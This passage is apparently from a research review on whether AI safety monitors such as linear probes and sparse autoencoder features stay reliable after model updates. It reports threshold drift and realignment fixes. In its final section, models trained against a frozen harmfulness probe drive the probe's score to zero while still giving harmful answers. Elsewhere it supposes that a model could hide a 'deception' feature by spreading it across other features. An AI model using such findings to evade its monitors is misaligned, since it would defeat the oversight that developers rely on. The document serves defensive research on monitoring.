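| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on the method | 1.9% | None |
| LoRA, separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
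| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The difference between quantization and fine-tuning makes sense because fine-tuning is meant to change what the model does, while quantization is meant to preserve it and seems to leave most of the model's internal geometry unchanged too.

Separate and merged corrections spoiled almost exactly the same probes, so the change in the weights was the cause, not the way the model was run. This also means the 1,440 LoRA cells come from only three corrections per model. The five versions of each probe were also trained on overlapping data. The percentages are therefore a less certain guide to other models and other fine-tuning than the number of cells would imply.

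Privacy probes failed most often, with large drops in 57.1% of cells, compared with 35.9% for harmful requests, 21.0% for high-stakes situations and 7.9% for refusal-compliance. Duan suggests that personal information is a narrow property that fine-tuning can easily displace, and that training the model to remove such information may have changed exactly what the probe read. But the refusal-compliance probe stayed comparatively stable after safety training, where the same reasoning would predict large drops. It also started with a median AUROC of 0.993, while the privacy probes started at 0.848, closer to the point where they would be unusable.

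Developers may be able to predict which probes to check first. Duan trained a predictor on facts available before testing the updated model, such as the type of update and the probe's original accuracy. For a type of update that wasn't in its training data, its predicted ranking of the damage correlated at 0.72 with the actual ranking, compared with 0.58 for the best simple lookup of past averages. It did little better than the lookup on a model that wasn't in its training data, which isn't surprising with only two models to learn from.

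### The signal usually survives

Duan fitted new probes on the updated models in 42 cells, and these probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC. This is somewhat expected, because all four monitors detect properties of the prompt.

A model that reads a request for explosives will probably keep some trace of it however its weights change, but it may not keep a readable trace of its own intentions. In a check of 12 cells, AUROC fell by 0.082 for frozen probes on the model's responses and by 0.030 for frozen probes on the prompts, but this doesn't show whether the information was lost or had moved.

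Longer training can degrade a frozen probe further. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) fitted probes on small language models and then continued to train the models. The probes' performance fell to near chance within 1,500 steps. Probes also failed when moved between models trained from different random starting points. A simple transformation of the new activations restored the old probes' performance in all nine cases, which shows that the information was still there.

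### Realigning the activations

The repair that Duan and Dingeto used needs no labels. An engineer runs the same prompts through the old model and the updated one and stores the activations in pairs. For prompt i, let hᵢ be the old activation and h′ᵢ the new one. The aim is to find a matrix M and a constant vector c that turn each new activation back into its old partner. Duan doesn't specify a fitting method, but the simplest is least squares, which makes

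Σ‖Mh′ᵢ + c − hᵢ‖²

as small as possible. The frozen probe then scores the transformed activation:

s = w·(Mh′ + c) + b

The prompts can be about anything, as long as they vary enough to show how the relevant directions have moved. A single map for each layer works for every probe on that layer. The engineer also needs the old model, or at least its stored activations.

This method pairs each new activation with the old activation for the same prompt. That gives it an advantage over aligning brain recordings by their distribution, which can match activity to the wrong intention. As one control, Duan shuffled the pairs, so that the map was fitted to turn the new activation for one prompt into the old activation for another. A second control replaced the map with a random rotation. Both controls made the probes perform much worse than leaving them unchanged, so the repair depended on the correct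 pairing.

Duan tested the method in 216 experimental conditions, using separate prompts to fit the map. The probe didn't need repair in 105 of them, and the map repaired it in the other 111. A probe counted as repaired if it regained half the lost AUROC or ended above 0.70, a lenient standard that the typical repair far exceeded. Privacy probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

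Dingeto used about 7,000 pairs per map and tested what kind of map was needed to restore the probes. Rotation alone, which preserves lengths and angles, recovered about half of what the probes had lost. Nearly full recovery required stretching or shearing in about 16 to 64 dimensions, and changes in one or four dimensions recovered almost nothing. This analysis covered three of the nine cases. Only one involved a probe that had degraded after its own model was updated, and the other two were transfers between separately trained models.

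Realignment can't recover information that the new model no longer holds in linear form. The realigned probe is a linear probe on the new activations, with weights Mᵀw, so it can't outperform the best linear probe fitted directly on them. Information can also become harder to read even when training doesn't reward the model for hiding it. When Dingeto stopped training a model to keep certain words readable, the AUROC of newly fitted probes for those words fell from about 0.99 to 0.84 within 250 steps.

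### Rotation is a poor guide to damage

The angle by which the safety direction has turned does not reliably show whether the old probe still works. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, turned the safety direction by 30 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC of the original probes changed by only −0.011 to +0.010. Across the models tested, the angle had no clear relation to the change in AUROC.

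Suppose the old probe direction is (1, 0) and the new one is (1, 0.6), which is 31 degrees away. If the activation's second coordinate is close to 0 for almost every prompt, both directions give almost the same scores. The angle counts every dimension equally, including those in which the activations hardly vary.

A probe can also avoid depending on the model's coordinates in the first place. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* replaces each activation with a list of its angles to a few hundred fixed examples, called anchors:

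rᵢ = arccos(h·aᵢ / (‖h‖‖aᵢ‖))

After an update, the engineer recomputes the anchor activations aᵢ with the new model. If the update has rotated all the activations, h and the anchors rotate together and the angles between them stay the same, so the old probe still works. These anchored probes degraded less than standard ones after LoRA and QLoRA updates of two Qwen models. They also transferred between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, where standard probes scored at chance even though the two models' activations have the same number of entries.

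However, anchored probes also fail sometimes. A probe that predicts whether a model will solve a mathematics problem scored 0.524 when moved to GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model scored about 0.785. Where transfer worked reasonably well by AUROC, the losses were larger with false alarms limited to 10%.

### Why the ranking can hold while the alarms change

A frozen threshold can fail even without the drops in AUROC that Duan counted. Shire and Kim tested their frozen 1% thresholds in 18 cases, each using one dataset and a pair of public model versions.

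In the worst case, updating the base model Mistral-7B v0.1 to its instruction-following version raised the false-positive rate (the share of harmless prompts flagged) from 1.01% to 15.12%. A service that handles a million harmless prompts a day would get about 151,000 false alarms instead of about 10,000. AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911, and it changed by no more than that in any other cell.

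For example, suppose a probe's scores for harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for harmful prompts follow the same distribution but with mean 3. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless prompts. Suppose an update to the model then adds the same amount to every score.

| Change in every score | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
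|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.983 |
| Up by 1 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.983 |
| Down by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 |

A uniform shift in scores does not change AUROC, as in the earlier two-dimensional example. But the threshold sits in the thin upper tail of the harmless scores, so a modest upward shift multiplies the number of harmless prompts above it.

The downward shift is more dangerous because the probe flags less and nobody complains. Shire and Kim found something close to this when Mistral-7B-Instruct went from v0.1 to v0.2. The share of harmful prompts flagged fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUROC was still 0.973. Of the 18 cells, this was the only one where the false-positive rate fell by half or more. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten others, and detection rose in all ten.

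Eight of those ten increases were among the nine cells in a first group, which mostly turned base models into assistants, and two were among the nine in a second group, which mostly updated models that were already assistants. The type of update may explain this difference, but Shire and Kim also fed the models raw text in the first group and mostly used each model's chat format in the second, so we can't separate the effect of the update from that of the input format.

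Changes in the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores explain most of the change in the false-positive rate. Shire and Kim took the harmless scores from before each update, shifted and rescaled them to match the new mean and standard deviation, and counted how many crossed the old threshold. In the second group, the result was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 90.5% of 63 cells, which covered several layers per model. Shifting the mean alone came that close in 73%. In the 22 cells where the false-positive rate had changed appreciably, adjusting both came that close in 77%.

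### Small movements in the wrong direction

The shift in scores can come from a tiny part of the change in the model. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B v0.1 on a general dataset, Alpaca, and on a safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. After 25 steps of safety training, the average harmless activation had moved a distance of 51, measured in standard deviations of its entries. This movement was nearly perpendicular to the probe's direction (cosine 0.041), but it was large enough to shift the average by about 2.1 along that direction (51 × 0.041). General training moved the activations by 29 with a cosine of −0.0013, a shift of about −0.04 along the probe's direction.

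The safety training therefore pushed harmless prompts towards the side the probe treats as harmful. After safety training, the probe's false-positive rate missed its target by over five times as much as after general training, measured on a logarithmic scale and averaged over layers. Each dataset had only one training run, and Shire and Kim offer the directional account as an interpretation, not a demonstrated cause. But it suggests that drift isn't always random relative to the probe, and that training that concerns harmfulness can move activations along a harmfulness probe's direction even if nobody has rewarded that movement.

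Measuring the overall similarity between the old and new activations can also miss this. In the update from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, the false-positive rate more than tripled even though CKA, a standard similarity measure where 1 means identical geometry, stayed at or above 0.993 at every layer.

### Why the two studies found different changes in AUROC

Duan found large drops in AUROC in nearly half the fine-tuning cells, but Shire and Kim found none in their main comparisons. The choice of layer probably explains part of the difference. Duan used the same six depths for every monitor, while Shire and Kim selected the layer where the original probe worked best. At other layers, Shire and Kim saw AUROC fall by up to 0.106.

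Which tokens a probe reads may matter too. Duan's probes read the last token of the prompt, while Shire and Kim's averaged over many tokens. When Shire and Kim used the last position instead, one AUROC fell by 0.048, slightly less than Duan's cutoff for a large drop, but this test also changed the selected layer. The studies also used different models, datasets and fine-tuning, and nobody has tested which of these differences matters most.

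### Why realignment often misses the threshold

A realigned probe can rank prompts as well as before and still raise too many false alarms. Shire and Kim fitted maps on 1,000 stored harmless prompts, kept the old threshold, and counted the false-positive rate as off target if it was too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5. They tested the same 18 cells plus nine fine-tuning runs of their own, for 27 cases in total. The rate was off target in all 27 cases with ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) and in 13 with a map restricted to a rotation and a shift. AUROC passed Duan's criteria in every case, both before and after the repair.

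The map is fitted to match the whole activation on average, but the false-positive rate depends on the top 1% of values of a single score. In the bell-curve example, if realignment removes most of a shift but leaves every score 0.3 too high, AUROC is the same as the original, but 2.1% of harmless prompts cross the threshold instead of 1%.

Ridge regression may also reduce the spread of the scores. A thousand prompts can't determine every entry of a map between activations with about 4,000 dimensions, and the ridge penalty tends to pull uncertain predictions towards the average. If the spread of the harmless scores shrinks from 1 to 0.8, the share above 2.33 falls from 1% to 0.2%, and detection can fall too. In Shire and Kim's tests of the shrinkage explanation, the mean and spread of the realigned scores accounted for the false-positive rate in every case for rotation maps, but only about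 60% of the time for ridge maps on released models, so something else was also changing the tail.

A developer who realigns a probe therefore still has to check its threshold. This is consistent with Duan's 111 successful repairs, which were judged by AUROC, a measure that does not depend on the threshold.

### Setting the threshold again

A simpler remedy worked. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model, scored them with the old probe and moved the threshold so that 1% of them reached it. The average false-positive rate on other harmless prompts returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine cells of the first group. The method needs no new labels, because the developer already knows the stored prompts are harmless.

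In the bell-curve example, if every score has risen by 1, the new threshold is 3.33, and the probe again flags 1% of harmless prompts and 75% of harmful ones. With real updates, a new threshold doesn't always fully restore detection. After the worst Mistral update, the new threshold caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, compared with 39.6% before the update. The old threshold caught 79.1% after the update, but it also produced many false alarms.

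Any one reset of the threshold is also less exact than the averages suggest. With 1,000 prompts, the threshold depends on roughly the tenth-highest score, so the true false-positive rate will typically differ from the 1% target by about 0.3 percentage points. The stored prompts also have to resemble the harmless prompts on which the developer wants to control the rate.

Correcting the average activation, the simple remedy for a baseline shift in a brain implant, can make a safety probe flag many harmless prompts. In the example, if half of the prompts used to fit the probe are harmful, the average score across all of them is 1.5. Ordinary traffic that is 1% harmful has an average score of only 0.03. An engineer who recentres the scores so that this traffic averages 1.5 raises every score by 1.47, and about 20% of harmless prompts then cross the threshold, even if the model hasn't changed.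 Shire and Kim saw the same kind of error when they re-estimated the mean and spread of the activations from mostly harmless traffic. False-positive rates were 5 to 24 times their target. The correction worked much better with a balanced set of harmful and harmless prompts.

The stored harmless prompts can also show whether a reset is needed. Shire and Kim estimated the new false-positive rate from the mean and spread of these prompts' scores. Across many layers of the models in the first group, this estimate caught 91.8% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved, and raised a false alarm in about 10% of the others. A check based on Duan's AUROC criteria caught 1.9%.

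### What changes when a low score is rewarded

For ordinary updates, there is fairly good evidence that the information a probe reads usually survives, while its coordinates, average or spread change. Most of this evidence concerns properties of the prompt and comes from open models with at most 9 billion parameters. None of the updates studied rewarded the model for lowering the probe's score, so the evidence doesn't show whether the information would stay readable, or the repairs would work, under an update that did.

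The repairs depend on harmless prompts to show what has happened to harmful ones. In the two-dimensional example, where the probe reads only the first coordinate, suppose an update leaves harmless requests at (0, 0) and moves harmful ones from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The stored harmless prompts score the same as before, so resetting the threshold or fitting a realignment map on them alone changes nothing. The probe now misses every harmful request, and only a test with known harmful prompts would reveal the failure.

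Training with a penalty on the probe's score is more likely than ordinary training to shift the model's activations on harmful prompts alone, because harmless prompts already score low and training can reduce the penalty mainly by lowering the scores of harmful ones.

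## Frozen sparse dictionaries followed through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

An outdated probe gives wrong readings for one property, whereas an outdated sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have thousands of labelled features, some still accurate and some not, and its output doesn't show which are which. Several groups have followed a fixed dictionary through training, but they have mostly measured how active its features are and have much less often checked whether the labels still fit.

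### One dictionary for thirteen checkpoints

Two SAEs fitted separately number their features arbitrarily, so feature 500 in one is unrelated to feature 500 in the other. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, avoided this by fitting one SAE and applying it to every checkpoint of a training run. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that were correct and appeared inside a required tag or box. They saved 13 checkpoints between step 0 and step 600 and focused on layer 27 of 28. The SAE for that layer had 12,288 features, with 32 active at a time.

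The set of active features moved steadily away from the original set during training. The overlap between the two (the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either) fell from 1.0 to 0.716. Two sets of 32 features with that overlap share about 27. Training also strengthened some features, and this change was less gradual, with about 86% of it complete by step 50, the first checkpoint after the start.

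Only about ten features changed substantially. Those that became stronger responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of mathematical formulas, and the breaks between paragraphs or reasoning steps, while those that became weaker responded to the people, objects and units in the problem, or to connecting text. The change was concentrated near the model's output. With a separate dictionary for each layer, the largest change in any feature's average value was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13 and 0.060 at layer 27. Elsewhere the paper reports a change of 0.47 for a single layer-27 feature, so these figures indicate where the change happened more reliably than how large it was.

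To test whether the strengthened features affected the answers, Du and colleagues added the features' directions to the original model's activations, a technique called steering.

| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | In the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original, steered | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

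According to the abstract, steering recovered about 80% of the gain, but in these results the steered model did slightly better than the trained one on every measure. The differences are within the margin of error, and the steering strength was the best of four tested. At twice that strength, the model gave no correct answers in the required format. Most of the gain came from putting answers in that format, which fits the labels of the strengthened features.

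However, this experiment steered the original model, so it doesn't show what the same directions do after training. In another experiment, the researchers removed the contribution of a set of features that seemed to support arithmetic from the trained model. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than one percentage point. The trained model therefore still used the arithmetic features for arithmetic. Yet boosting them in the original model recovered only about 6 of the 34 percentage points that reinforcement learning had added, so a feature's effect seems to depend on the rest of the model.

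### What the shared dictionary could hide

Du and colleagues fitted their dictionary on activations from all the checkpoints. This gives a common set of coordinates for comparing checkpoints after training, but it is an easier test than monitoring, where a developer who labels a dictionary today and updates the model next month can't include next month's activations. If training creates a new direction, a dictionary fitted on all the checkpoints can include a feature for it, while one fitted beforehand can only represent it with old features or leave it out.

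The dictionary also left 52.1% of the variance in the activations unexplained at the start of training and 53.9% at the end. The small increase is reassuring about the dictionary's general condition, but it leaves room for new signals. Suppose that training adds a signal whose variance is a fraction v of the original total, and that the dictionary captures none of it. The unexplained share becomes

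(0.521 + v) / (1 + v),

which reaches 0.539 when v is about 0.04. A completely invisible signal with 4% of the original variance would therefore produce no more than the increase that the researchers saw. If the signal replaced something else that the dictionary was already missing, the unexplained share might not rise at all. Small signals can matter, as in the probe experiments where a slight movement in the wrong direction caused many false alarms.

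The features depend partly on the choice of dictionary. When the researchers fitted several kinds of SAE to the same activations and matched the most strengthened features across them, the matched directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.30, compared with about 0.05 for random directions. The dictionaries therefore agreed to some extent but did not find the same features. The overall pattern, with formatting features growing stronger and content features weaker, held across the designs.

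### Dictionaries fitted before the change

Google's Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries allow a stricter test because they predate the fine-tuning. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained four copies of Gemma 3 1B on example answers, each for a different task, and compared them with the original model on the same held-out texts. The comparison used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. These are the values at the end of training, using the largest dictionaries, which have 262,144 features per layer:

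| Training task | Activations, layer 22 | SAE codes, layer 7 | SAE codes, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool use, with only 50 training examples | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

The activations hardly seem to move, while the codes change a great deal. This can happen when the activations share a large component. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 because their first coordinates are large and equal. But a feature that reads the second coordinate with a threshold of 0.5 is on for the first vector and off for the second.

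But codes can also exaggerate a change. If a feature's value slips from 0.51 to 0.49, it falls below the threshold and its value in the code drops from 0.51 to 0. Chopra did not compare the effect of fine-tuning with that of random changes of the same size, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in the codes reflects a change in what the model represents.

To find out which features were involved, Chopra calculated the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved the activations, pushed the original activations along them, and recorded which features switched on or off. A language model then sorted these features into seven categories, using descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public database. Although the numbers are small, computer code was the largest category at layer 22 for both the inference task (four of ten features) and the mathematics task (five of 20), neither of which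 involves programming.

Chopra suggests that fine-tuning repurposes code features as general scaffolding for structured text. If so, "code" is no longer a good label for them. But the label may have been too narrow from the start, or fine-tuning may have changed how the model handles code as a side effect. These explanations are hard to tell apart without new feature descriptions from the fine-tuned models, because the existing ones all come from the original model.

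The paper also concludes that safety training mainly disrupts early layers, because it counted 30 switched features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. These counts are weak evidence because the analysis took ten features from each direction it flagged as unusual. They show only that it flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. In the table, safety training changed the codes more at layer 22 than at layer 7.

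*DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more optimistic result for diffusion language models, which start with masked text and fill in the words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. The researchers fitted dictionaries to two of these models and applied dictionaries from a base model to an instruction-tuned one. They report that the features stay stable through instruction tuning. This need not conflict with the Gemma results, because a dictionary can keep reconstructing activations well even when the model relies on different features.

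Their results also show that good predictions don't prove that a dictionary has captured everything in a model's activations. Researchers often test a dictionary by replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstructions and checking how much worse the model's predictions become. In the early layers of one diffusion model, this replacement sometimes improved the predictions, even though the reconstruction was still incomplete.

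### One feature with a different direction in each model

A frozen SAE assumes that each feature keeps its direction. Crosscoders drop this assumption by fitting one list of features to two models at once, with a separate decoder for each:

z = ReLU(E₁h₁ + E₂h₂ + e)

ĥ₁ = D₁z + d₁ and ĥ₂ = D₂z + d₂

Here h₁ and h₂ are the first and second models' activations for the same token. A feature's columns in D₁ and D₂ are its directions in the first and second models, respectively.

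Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used crosscoders to compare base models with versions trained on the same data, either by imitating example answers or by reinforcement learning. They measured the length of each feature's direction in each model, as the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and divided the trained model's length by the total for both models. A ratio near 0.5 means both models use the feature about equally, and a ratio near 1 means it belongs to the trained model. Most features were near 0.5 under both kinds of training. Imitation quickly added many specialised features, while reinforcement learning made more limited changes that continued to develop.

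The ratio compares the lengths of a feature's directions in the two models and ignores where they point, so a ratio near 0.5 doesn't show that a frozen dictionary will work well after reinforcement learning. Suppose a frozen SAE has features A, B and C, with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The original model represents a harmful request as (1, 0, 0), so feature A is labeled "harmful request". After training, the model represents the same request as (0, 0.6, 0.8), which has no component along A. A crosscoder can describe this as one feature with a different direction in each model, and because both directions have length 1, the ratio is 0.5.

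The frozen SAE would now show A at zero and B and C at half strength. If B means "chemistry" and C means "instructions", both labels would also fit a harmless school experiment. The model still represents the concept, but no single feature of the frozen dictionary identifies it. The ratios show that "shared" has a weaker meaning in crosscoder research than a monitoring team would need, but not whether anything like this constructed example happened in the trained models.

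Shi and colleagues also tested what some features do. They looked for features that were stronger in the reinforcement-learning model on problems that only it solved. Disabling these features made the reinforcement-learning model worse, and amplifying them improved the base model, even on new tasks. This is good evidence that the features, whatever their directions, help both models solve problems.

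### Using the dictionary to assign credit

In all of these experiments, researchers used the dictionary only to observe the model. In *SAEPO*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead made a frozen SAE part of training. Rewarding only final answers gives every token in a correct solution the same credit, including irrelevant words and mistakes that the model later corrected, and they wanted to fix this.

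Their method generates eight solutions to each question and divides them into correct and incorrect ones. The SAE encodes every token of every solution, using the current model's activations. For each token, the method then measures how similar its code is to codes in the other correct solutions (s⁺) and in the other incorrect solutions (s⁻). The token's score is

S = ρ(s⁺ − s⁻),

where ρ is smaller when nearly all the solutions are correct or nearly all are wrong. After rescaling the scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the method adds them to the usual credit for the final answer:

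A = A_answer + 2S.

This gives the dictionary a lot of influence. If four of the eight solutions are correct, A_answer is about +1 for every token in those four and −1 for every token in the others. If a token in a correct solution scores one standard deviation below average, it gets 1 − 2 = −1, so training makes it less likely even though the answer was right.

The pressure acts directly on which words the model produces, not on how it encodes them. During each update, the training algorithm treats the scores as fixed numbers and sends no gradient through the SAE. It makes high-scoring tokens more likely, but doesn't adjust the activations for a given text to raise their score. The encoding can still drift, because the same weights produce both the words and the activations.

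The target also varies from question to question, as it did from trial to trial in the monkeys' cursor task. A feature's score depends on which solutions to that question were correct, so no feature scores well on every question. Still, across questions, features for geometric shapes and calculations tended to score well, and features for punctuation and words such as "if" and "so" tended to score badly.

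Over three runs with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using the scores raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks to 39.3%, compared with 36.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning. In a single run with the sign of the scores reversed, accuracy fell to 25.5%.

Zhao and colleagues then gave the same texts to the model before and after training and listed the 1,000 most frequently active features each time. Between 94.3% and 97.1% of the original features were still on the list after training. The cosine similarity between the activations and their reconstructions fell from 0.957 to between 0.932 and 0.940 on mathematics, and by less on code. They take these results as support for using the same dictionary throughout training.

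The result is encouraging, but it covers only the 1,000 most common features, or 1.5% of a dictionary of 65,536, so it would probably exclude a feature for something rare, such as a particular kind of dangerous request. There is no matching figure for ordinary reinforcement learning, so we can't tell whether using the dictionary in training made its features more or less stable. The percentages describe which features are common across a whole collection of texts, so they aren't comparable with the 0.716 that Du and colleagues found.

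### Penalising changes in features

Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, put the SAE directly into the training objective. Their aim was to teach a model a series of tasks without making it forget earlier ones. Let dᵢ be the average absolute change in feature i compared with the original model, measured on the training texts. The model then minimises

L = L_task + βL_protect + αL_guide

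L_protect = average over i of pᵢ · max(0, dᵢ − ε_s)²

L_guide = average over i of max(0, ε_p·mᵢ − dᵢ)².

The score mᵢ is near 1 for features the new task uses and near 0 for the rest, and pᵢ = 1 − mᵢ. The first penalty applies when a protected feature has changed by more than ε_s, and the second when a feature the task uses has changed by less than a required minimum. Unlike in SAEPO, the gradient passes through the frozen SAE into the model, so training directly adjusts how the model encodes a given text.

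Ning and colleagues first set each penalty to 5% of the task loss at the amount of change that ordinary fine-tuning produces, then doubled the weight of the second penalty for Gemma-2 9B. By the last task, the model's protection penalty was typically 3.6 times the task loss. The size of a loss is only a rough guide to how strongly it affects the weights, but this penalty was clearly more than a minor correction.

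With this method, the model's average score after eight tasks was 0.539, compared with 0.379 for unprotected training. A version that also stored 200 text sequences from each earlier task and penalised changes on them reached 0.559.

The two penalties have opposite effects for someone who relies on the feature labels. The first helps keep a protected feature's values stable, but only on the texts used in training. A feature for the Byzantine Empire is at zero throughout a set of biomedical questions, so its measured change is zero even if it has stopped responding to Byzantine history. Storing earlier texts helps only if some of them mention the subject. The second penalty pushes the features that are most active in the new task to change their values on the same text, either up or down.

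| Study | Dictionary fitted on | Role of the dictionary in training | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | All 13 checkpoints | None | Correct answers in the required format |
| Chopra | The original model | None | The example answers |
| Zhao and colleagues | The original model | Scores each token, with no gradient through the SAE | Correct answers, and text with codes like those of correct answers |
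| Ning and colleagues | The original model | Penalises changes, with a gradient through the SAE | Good task performance, little change in protected features and some change in the others |

### Testing whether a label still fits

A feature's meaning can change even when reconstruction stays good and overlap stays high. Suppose feature A responds to multiplication and feature B to addition, and training swaps them so that A responds to addition and B to multiplication. The dictionary still reconstructs the activations as well as before. If the two operations are equally common, both features are also active as often as before, so the overlap is 100% even though both labels are now wrong. This swap is analogous to reassociation, in which monkeys used familiar patterns of neural activity for different movements.

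Comparing the features token by token on the same text would expose the swap, because the word "plus" would activate B in the old model and A in the new one. Zhao and colleagues ran identical texts through both models but reported only how common each feature was overall. Keeping the text fixed matters because training also changes what a model writes. In one run by Du and colleagues, the average answer to a training problem shrank from 205 tokens to nine. Features for reasoning steps would be rarer in such short answers even if their meanings had not changed.

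A feature's label can still be right after its activations change, since the feature may respond more weakly to the same concept. Researchers could test the meaning more directly by giving a language model the old descriptions and checking how well it predicts which texts activate each feature in the new model. If the predictions are much less accurate than they were for the original model, the label no longer fits, and a new description can show what the feature now responds to. The texts should include some that strongly activate the feature in the new model, because it may have kept its old meaning and gained another. Automatic labels are also imprecise, so it would help to label the original model's features twice and see how much the descriptions vary when the model hasn't changed.

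Both tests concern what activates a feature. Causal tests, such as steering or removing the feature in the changed model, show how it affects the output, which may not match what activates it. After the swap, adding A's direction might make the model write additions, which would mean that later layers had adapted to the new code. If the model still wrote multiplications, what activates the feature would have changed but its effect would not, and a single label could not describe the feature properly.

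Zhao and colleagues tested whether the score tracked correctness by making small edits to solutions, such as changing 8 × 3 = 24 to 8 × 3 = 25, and recalculating the scores of the edited tokens. Introducing an error lowered the score by 0.58 standard deviations on average, and correcting one raised it by 0.16. The solutions came from the base model. Repeating the test on the trained model would show whether the score still tracked correctness after training had relied on it.

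An even more direct experiment would choose a feature for its label, such as "deception", train a model to keep that feature's activation low, and then check what the feature means. Neither of the training methods here does this. SAEPO compares whole codes, and the penalties in *From Weights to Features* choose features by how active they are. Zhao and colleagues mention other methods that use SAE features in preference training or in reward models, and the experiment would fit naturally there. Penalising one feature would put more concentrated pressure on its label than these experiments do. The model could lower the reading by becoming less deceptive, or by spreading the same concept over B and C.

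## Training a model directly against frozen and refitted probes

Researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen ran a version of that experiment with probes instead of SAE features. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, they trained language models to lower a probe's score for harmfulness or dishonesty, then checked how the models behaved and whether a newly fitted probe could still detect the property. They trained some models against the same frozen probe throughout, much as Monkey P used one unchanging decoder. For others, they refitted the probe after every update to the model.

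### The loss and the three regimes

Two of the models readily answered harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no built-in moderation, and a copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusal behaviour removed. For the honesty experiments, the researchers used Qwen3-14B, which writes out its reasoning before answering.

They fitted the harmfulness probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from the *BeaverTails* dataset (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Crowdworkers had judged each answer together with its question, checking for 14 kinds of harm. The crowdworkers agreed about 82% of the time on whether a question-answer pair was safe, so some of the labels are debatable. The dishonesty probes used labelled honest and deceptive answers from Liars' Bench, a dataset for testing lie detectors.

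A probe gives each token of an answer a score z, and a score above zero means "harmful" or "dishonest". With a single probe, the model minimises

L = L_probe + βL_KL

L_probe = average over tokens of max(0, 1 + z).

The first term is a hinge loss. A token that scores 2 adds 3 to the sum, one that scores −0.5 adds 0.5, and one that scores −1 or less adds nothing. The second term penalises the model when its word predictions differ from the original model's on ordinary, harmless conversations. Its weight β was 4 for Llama and 16 for the other two models.

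At each step of the harmfulness training, the current model answered eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, and the probe scored the answers. The gradient then passed through the probe into the model. Training lasted 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty. It included no examples of good refusals, so apart from the second term, the probe provided the only training signal.

The researchers mainly compared a single linear probe with a set of 16 probes that read non-linear features of the activation and raise an alarm if any one of them fires. They tried each under three regimes. A frozen probe kept its original weights. For a continuously updated probe, they refitted the probe after each change to the model, starting from the probe's latest weights. In the third regime, they discarded the probe after each change and fitted a new one from scratch. Both kinds of refitting used the original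 labelled answers, which the researchers ran through the current model to get new activations.

### Low scores with and without better behaviour

With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 for every model and type of probe. The scale comes from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* by Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), and runs from 0 to 1. A language model judges whether an answer refuses the request, and how specific and convincing it is:

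score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

With refitted probes, harmfulness fell much further. These are the average scores on 40 harmful requests that the researchers had kept aside:

| Probe during training | Mistral, one linear probe | Mistral, 16 probes | Llama, one linear probe | Llama, 16 probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
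| Continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Refitted from scratch | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

The table shows one step from each run. Among the steps that kept at least 95% of the original model's average performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, it is the one with the lowest harmfulness on a different set of 100 requests. For comparison, the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its refusals intact, scored 0.09.

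The table doesn't show whether updating a probe works better than refitting it from scratch. The ranking differs between the two Llama columns, and the measurements are noisy. The two Llama models that score 0.22 here score 0.35 and 0.38 elsewhere in the study. The gap between frozen and refitted probes is much larger than these differences in most cases, and it appeared in both models with all four probe designs the researchers tried.

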